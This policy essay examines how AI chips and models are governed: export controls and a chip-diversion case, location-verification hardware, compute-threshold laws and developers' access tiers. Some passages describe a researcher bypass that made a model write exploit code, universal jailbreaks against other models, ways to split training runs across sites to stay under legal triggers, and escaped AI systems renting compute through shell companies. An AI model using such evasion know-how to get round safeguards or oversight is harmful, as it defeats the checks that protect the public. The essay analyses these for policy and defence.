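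The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may face restrictions on future purchases. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

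Much now depends on how well cloud companies know their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they verify identities, keep records and cut off customers who break the rules. A provider can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not what they compute. It may also have trouble tracing a customer's real owner through a chain of holding companies.

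### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known case of suspected diversion. Its history would have given a careful supplier reason to ask questions. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that history from *New York Times* reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States stopped sales to Chinese companies worldwide, a holding company belonging to the businesswoman Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singaporean firm. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba had promised to be its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Suppliers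 needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

US prosecutors allege that some of the hardware went to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (8 December 2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman accused of conspiring with a co-founder of a large American server maker, one of its sales managers and others. They allegedly conspired to send Nvidia-equipped servers to Megaspeed's customers and others in China, including some with ties to the Chinese military. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who was buying. He and the sales manager are fugitives, while the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

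The charges are unproven, though a broker in the case pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). US officials also allege that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, is a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies.

Nobody has said publicly how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. Huang testified that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He had a personal relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang asked him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favour to her, according to the House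 Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

It is also unclear how much of Megaspeed's activity was illegal. Shipping controlled chips to China without a licence was a crime, but the agency had long distinguished that from letting a company like Alibaba use chips in South-East Asia over the internet. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. An estimate of Megaspeed's purchases therefore cannot be used as an estimate of smuggling.

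The case also showed the limits of a seller's own checks. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. Suppliers can sell to Aivres freely because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. The November rule requires a licence if the chips are then exported to Singapore, but the sale to Aivres remains legal.

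### Four bills in Congress

A law would be harder to undo than an agency's rule. By mid-November, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists their main provisions. The House has put three of the bills into its final version of the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
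|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more say over exports | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track the location of advanced chips | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines for China | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law |
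| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad | Not among the three bills in that version |

The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved the three measures, which removed one obstacle. A similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, but the Megaspeed affair has since turned many members of both parties against the company.

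If the AI Overwatch Act covers only Blackwell-class chips, it would not stop sales of the older H200. The November rule already does much of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do, but it does so by attaching conditions to hardware exports. That bill would give the Commerce Department direct authority over remote access, and a future administration could not remove that authority by withdrawing a rule.

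### Controls built into the chip

Inspectors can count the servers in a warehouse, but they can't easily tell whether the machines work. In the March 2026 charges against the two men from the server maker, prosecutors alleged that the conspirators displayed dummy servers to pass inspections after sending the real ones to China. Chips with a built-in way to verify their identity and location would be harder to fake.

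*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a way to check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a maximum on the chip's distance from the server. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds.

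Location checks work well for telling Singapore from Shenzhen but badly for telling Shenzhen from neighboring Hong Kong. They fail if someone extracts a chip's key and puts it in a device that stays behind when the chip is moved. They also can't detect remote use, so a chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing uses all day would pass every check. If a chip stops responding, the authorities learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone.

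Location checks are the most practical of these controls, because recent Nvidia chips already have hardware that can sign messages. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that customers could use to verify where their chips were, starting with Blackwell. Smugglers would not install it, so the effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on whether regulators make such checks compulsory and what happens to chips that fail them.

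*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), from RAND, examines more intrusive designs. With offline licensing, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence, so a smuggled chip would slow down once the licence expired. Another design would let a chip exchange data quickly only with an approved set of other chips. A buyer could then run models on a small group but could not combine thousands of chips for a large training run.

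Neither design is ready for use against a determined state. Both would need secure new hardware, which takes years to develop, and neither would affect the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold. The owner of a smuggled chip can also take it apart in a laboratory, and one successful method might unlock every chip of the same model. Whoever issued the licences could disable customers' data centres, and so could a hacker who stole the signing keys.

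Buyers may therefore refuse chips with such features. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that a kill switch would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. This is a good objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a location check that cannot change how the chip runs. Governments using such checks to verify a treaty would also need a design that both sides trusted.

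### How much gets through?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on reported cases and assumptions about how many go undetected.

Later prosecutions are consistent with large-scale smuggling. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), one company owner faces charges over servers worth more than $300 million. The March 2026 case involves about $2.5 billion. If a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. That is only about 0.3 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so it would barely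 change a country's share of the world's compute. But it would give a single developer enough chips for three training clusters of 20,000 each.

The amount of rented capacity is harder to estimate because the contracts are private, but the companies' behaviour suggests that it matters. After the Megaspeed story broke, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad before Washington restricted it. Moonshot also expects slower releases without overseas compute.

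*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a dataset of large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about their clusters. It also counts clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia whose customers are Chinese counts as Malaysian.

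The effect on Chinese models is harder to judge. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed many American researchers in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rule. This shows that the gap in the rule helped DeepSeek, and also that a skilled team could do a lot with slower connections. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Chinese open-weight models have nonetheless stayed within months of the frontier, and no one can observe how close they would have come without the controls. A shortage of compute may also limit the quality of a country's best model less than it limits how many copies the country can run and how many experiments its researchers can do.

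### Would China build its own chips anyway?

Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He argues that Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei. Their money pays for better Huawei chips, and their engineers write software for those chips instead of Nvidia's. In his account, Huawei can eventually sell abroad too, and the United States loses the revenue and the power to withhold chips.

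The main reply is that Chinese factories have struggled to make enough AI chips to meet demand. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Suppose Chinese developers want a million chips and domestic factories can make 300,000. If the US lets Nvidia sell them another 400,000, the factories still sell everything they make, and the developers end up with 700,000 instead of 300,000. Foreign sales would displace domestic ones only once the factories could meet most of the demand.

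China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the American export controls of 2022, and in 2025 its government discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips they could legally get. Selling China more American chips would not guarantee that it kept relying on them. But the controls shield Chinese chipmakers from competition, which gives investors more reason to build factories, and developers who have rewritten their software for Chinese chips may not switch back. The controls probably speed up China's shift to its own chips in the long run, even if they reduce its supply for several years.

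How long that takes depends heavily on manufacturing equipment. China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, but it has been able to buy some older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which can also make advanced chips, though more slowly and with more defects. McGuire expects the MATCH Act to stop the export of all of them. Restricting chips while selling the machines that make them would be the worst combination, because it would give Chinese companies both a reason to replace American chips and the means to do it.

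People who expect very powerful AI within a few years tend to favour strict controls, since a temporary chip shortage in China would come when it matters most. If such AI is fifteen years away, controls that help China build a complete chip industry look much worse.

### Rules aimed at a rival state

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the January 2025 rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors", but that rule and its successors sort buyers mainly by country. Restrictions on Chinese companies would not apply to an extortion gang in Europe, which wouldn't need many chips anyway. The gang could run Qwen3-235B on a single rented eight-chip server, and the limit on rented compute is about 95 times that server's capacity. Export controls also would not hinder a misaligned system in its developer's own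 data centre or an American official who misused a model.

The controls could still affect criminals indirectly. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so slowing those developers may delay the release of models with dangerous new skills that anyone can download. Thieves and escaped AI systems may also find it harder to rent large amounts of compute if cloud companies get better at identifying their customers.

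They would have less trouble getting small amounts of compute. An escaped system that rented sixteen H100s through a European shell company would use about 2 per cent of the amount that the November rule treats as significant. Even if the company had a Chinese parent, the data centre would not need a licence to serve it.

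## Can the law pick out dangerous models by their training compute?

Export controls limit which countries get chips, but they don't limit what a developer in San Francisco or Paris can train. To cover those developers, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws with compute thresholds, which impose extra duties on a developer once a model's training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for danger because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists.

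A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts. Suppose a company plans to train a model that uses 200 billion weights for every token on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the run will take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 70 days for this run. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that is slightly over the threshold.

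Large training runs are hard to hide. At the same efficiency, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour and leave invoices and electricity bills. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. A developer that lied would probably leave evidence, but a regulator would have to look for it.

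### What the rules require

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish transparency reports and, for large developers, a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
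| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European law, the most elaborate, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so notice is usually due before training ends and often before it starts. The developer can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but not by promising safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model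 below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the Commission can demand access to a model, order its developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 companies received requests, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

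New York's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The New York law covers both misuse and loss of control. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The cause could be expert help with a weapon, an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

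The reporting duty is narrower for theft of a model's weights and for loss of control, which count as critical incidents only if they result in death or injury. Under those clauses, Heron's developer would not have had to report the gang's theft until the blackout hurt somebody, and the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so other developers may not learn from them.

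President Biden's order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced the 10^26 figure. It also set a lower threshold, which the two state laws lack, of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days at full speed. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody learned how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to cheat.

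### How many models are over the thresholds?

Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train and another 22 that may have. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26).

The totals must be higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

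Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly because frontier training compute grows about 5× a year, enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. No known model had reached the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order, but Grok-3 passed it sixteen months later.

A growing list of models strains the regulator as well as the companies. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit did not grow, each employee would be responsible for three to eight models by the end of 2028.

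France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supports a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the number without new legislation. In April 2026 it had still not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An internal note from earlier that year made a review of the threshold a priority but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). That order is odd, because those criteria would help officials identify dangerous models that the threshold misses.

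Whether the threshold should rise depends on what it is for. The Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model can drop out of the category as others overtake it. That makes sense if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models, where a loss of control would probably start. It makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is no safer after a better one is released.

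### Dangerous models below the threshold

If better algorithms make training 3× more efficient each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP to train takes about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, a 27-fold drop. The compute needed falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months. If efficiency improves 2× a year, the ability takes 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, and at 6× a year it takes 4.6 × 10^23.

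If the compute needed for the ability fell by a factor of 60 each year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, it would drop below the EU's threshold in under seven months. That estimate includes what followers gain from stronger models. A law against misuse has to account for those gains, because a follower's model is equally dangerous however its developer caught up. Raising the threshold to keep the list short would therefore exclude more of these models.

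This can happen within the rules through distillation. Suppose the 200-billion-weight model in the earlier example writes a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model. Generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the smaller model on them and other data takes 5 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, including any discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model's total is therefore 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold, even though its skills come partly from a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

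Fine-tuning needs even less compute. The Stack reports that a company that modifies someone else's model falls under the EU's general-purpose AI rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $11 million of rented H100 time. This exempts the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but also anyone who strips out a model's refusals, which takes far less compute. An extortion gang would be unlikely to notify the EU even if the rules covered it. The law still requires the original developer to assess the risks before release.

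Extra compute used when a model is run does not count towards any of these thresholds. If the example model worked on one problem for 100 million tokens, it would use about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than two-millionths of its training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) imagines an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it surely varies by task. Barnett adds that if dangerous abilities require enormous amounts of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and governments can monitor those clusters.

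Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to detect, but doesn't change the total compute, on which the legal duties depend. Twenty sites with 500 H100s each have as many chips as one site with 10,000, but every site would be below the limit of about 760 chips that triggers the November export rule. Each site could train its own copy of the model for a few hours, and then the sites could exchange and combine their changes. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the example model is 400 gigabytes and takes about five minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second.

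Training across several sites would cost more than using a single site, because infrequent exchanges between them can make training less efficient. Cloud companies could look for customers who accumulate suspicious amounts of chip time, but a customer can divide its orders among several companies. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that such training produces, though a competent developer might be able to disguise the bursts.

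### Is a crude filter good enough?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and much of a model's ability now depends on how people use it. GPT-5 supports her argument because it outperformed GPT-4.5 despite very likely using less training compute. The evidence favours Hooker if thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

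Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, whose work Ansari also discusses, defend compute thresholds only as a practical way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They accept that thresholds need to be combined with tests of capability and monitoring after release. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Most developers never have to think about the law, as they would if everyone had to prove their models safe.

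A filter like this is only as good as the examination that follows it, and it does nothing about models it doesn't select. It is fairly well suited to loss of control, because the largest developers' training runs will be far above any likely threshold, but poorly suited to misuse that doesn't require the most capable models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is below even the European threshold.

Lawmakers could instead pick out dangerous models by testing their capabilities. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, and testing would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But a test requires at least a partly trained model, so a government can't rely on it for notice of a training run before the run begins. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability or its worst behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers.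 This avoids the problem of an outdated threshold but depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

Company size is simpler to check. New York and California use revenue to put the heaviest duties on developers that can afford them, but a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having to register or publish a safety framework in New York, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

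Research spending would be a better measure than revenue. It would include the experiments, reinforcement learning and staff behind a model like GPT-5, whatever the size of its final training run. It would also cover a company's internal models, one of which did most of the damage in the July break-in. But it would miss small teams with unusually good methods, such as Magic's.

The law should probably cover any developer that meets at least one of several conditions. A developer would have to give notice before a large training run, accept inspections of the whole company if it spent heavily on research, and take on duties if tests showed that a model was dangerous, regardless of the model's compute. The Commission can already designate models below its compute threshold, which is a step in this direction if it has the staff to find them.

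### Permission and delay

No law in force requires developers to get permission before training a model. Amodei's November 2026 plan, in the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, would come closer to requiring it. The plan calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

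How much such a wait slows a company depends on what it can do in the meantime. If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and work on its successor stops for 90 days, the cycle lengthens to nine months and progress slows by a third. If its researchers keep working with the older model, they lose less time. The wait would be useful only if the evaluators had enough access to find problems in that time.

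The law would also need to define "much stronger". Training compute is a poor measure, as GPT-5 showed, and pre-training loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards. A combination of loss, test results and the model's contribution to the company's own research would be harder to game, but also harder to write into a statute.

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was less demanding than this plan. According to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The standard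 of proof is a serious weakness because the developer would hold much of the evidence, and a risk that is already imminent may leave little time for a court case.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced their own bill on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million, about thirty times New York's maximum for a repeat offence.

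The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Under an accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic wrote a draft of the law that would govern it, and a company with billions in revenue can pay for evaluators and lawyers far more easily than a new competitor can. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, supported Amodei's earlier call to slow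 down, but their support does little to rebut the charge, since established companies would all benefit from rules that kept others out.

A better reply is that lawmakers can place the burden on the leading companies. High thresholds and revenue tests exempt most start-ups, and a waiting period for the strongest models would give other companies time to catch up. Anthropic would be among the first companies it delayed. Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak, as safety advocates feared the leaked draft would. Exempting small companies would not address that fear. Having public officials choose the evaluators and receive their findings directly would help more.

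## How can developers limit who uses or steals a finished model?

While lawmakers argue over such rules, the company that trained a model decides what happens to it. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to a few chosen users, sell access to everyone or publish the weights. If it keeps the weights private, it can also add safeguards to the service and protect the files from theft.

### From fifty partners to the public

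In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell openly, so it created Project Glasswing to give the model first to organisations whose software many people depend on. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June these partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

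On 9 June, nine weeks after the first partners got access, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Anyone could use the first, Claude Fable 5. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. The second, Claude Mythos 5, did not have the hacking safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

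Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The controls came after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

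If Anthropic's account is right, the government withdrew a product worldwide over a bypass that gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for rating bypasses. It would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it.

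### Checking who is asking

Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Anthropic's current restricted model, Mythos 5.2, through separate verification programmes. Anthropic keeps their requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. When Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced the previous version in September, only a set of American organisations could use it.

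OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for individuals and organisations doing defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for, is for authorised security assessments that can involve attacking a system to test it. Even Red members need separate approval for the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Members may not resell access or use it on systems they have no permission to test.

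An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and protect the account with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Without the security key, criminals could steal an approved researcher's password instead of applying for access.

Google ran a smaller experiment in April 2025, when it offered a security model called Sec-Gemini to selected organisations and researchers. It has since taken part in Glasswing as a user of Anthropic's model.

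Identity checks can fail. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access and asked them to apply again. Even a working check reveals little about what an applicant intends. The contractor who sold Heron to the gang would have passed one. Checks do give investigators a name and make it harder for banned users to return.

They also give AI developers a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A large bank is easy to vet and has staff to fill in the forms. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone may have neither advantage, even though attackers would be just as interested in the program.

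### A proposal for three tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies to make these decisions. Their first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. The second, for research and business, would require identity checks and records of use, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The third contains frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use and whose weights nobody could publish.

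An evaluator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these ratings calls for. Heron might be mediocre at everything except finding flaws in grid software, but it would still go in the third tier because it works on critical infrastructure. Its developer could not lower that tier by declaring it a teaching aid.

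Compute thresholds can miss small specialised models, which this rule could still place in the top tier. But the rule depends on tests that can measure dangerous skills, and the second tier is very broad. Toh and Jain would allow open weights for some models in that tier, so most of the difficult decisions would be about which ones. A national body also couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing a model that the body had placed in the third tier.

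### Refusals, filters and bans

Once people can use a model, the first safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Developers also add classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Staff and software search past use for suspicious patterns, and the company can close the accounts involved.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the second of these layers with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Adding classifiers to refusal training cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests and raised the cost of running it by about 24 per cent.

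Fable 5's filters were much broader. At launch they diverted requests to a weaker model in just under 5 per cent of sessions, but some subjects were affected far more than others. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all questions about biology so it could release the model sooner for everything else. In one small outside test with exam questions, the filters stopped all 15 on high-school biology and none on mathematics or philosophy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. The update mainly helped students and doctors, while questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model.

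The hacking filters were loosened a month later. They let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not write exploits for them, and programmers using it had about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session. None of these percentages measures the share of remaining blocks that stopped somebody dangerous.

Seriously harmful requests are probably a tiny share of the total. Suppose a service gets ten million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and its filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests while wrongly stopping 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. To wrongly stop only one harmless request for each harmful one it catches, the filter would have to make about a thousand times fewer mistakes on harmless requests. A developer can reasonably accept a poor ratio if the harm is a pandemic, but it is much harder to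 justify for minor hacking that any free model could help with.

Filters also work better when the company can ban people. If each harmful request has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The attacker can get back to 63 per cent by opening twenty accounts, which is easy unless the company requires a passport and a security key for each account rather than just an e-mail address.

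In practice, attempts aren't independent, because a technique that works once may work again. Testers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for one in Fable 5, and they had found none after more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Two other closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, have done far worse. The Next Web reports that hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked when the non-profit FAR.AI tested them.

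### What publication takes away

Most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model itself. People who download the weights can leave out the classifiers, keep no records, ignore any ban and skip fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks.

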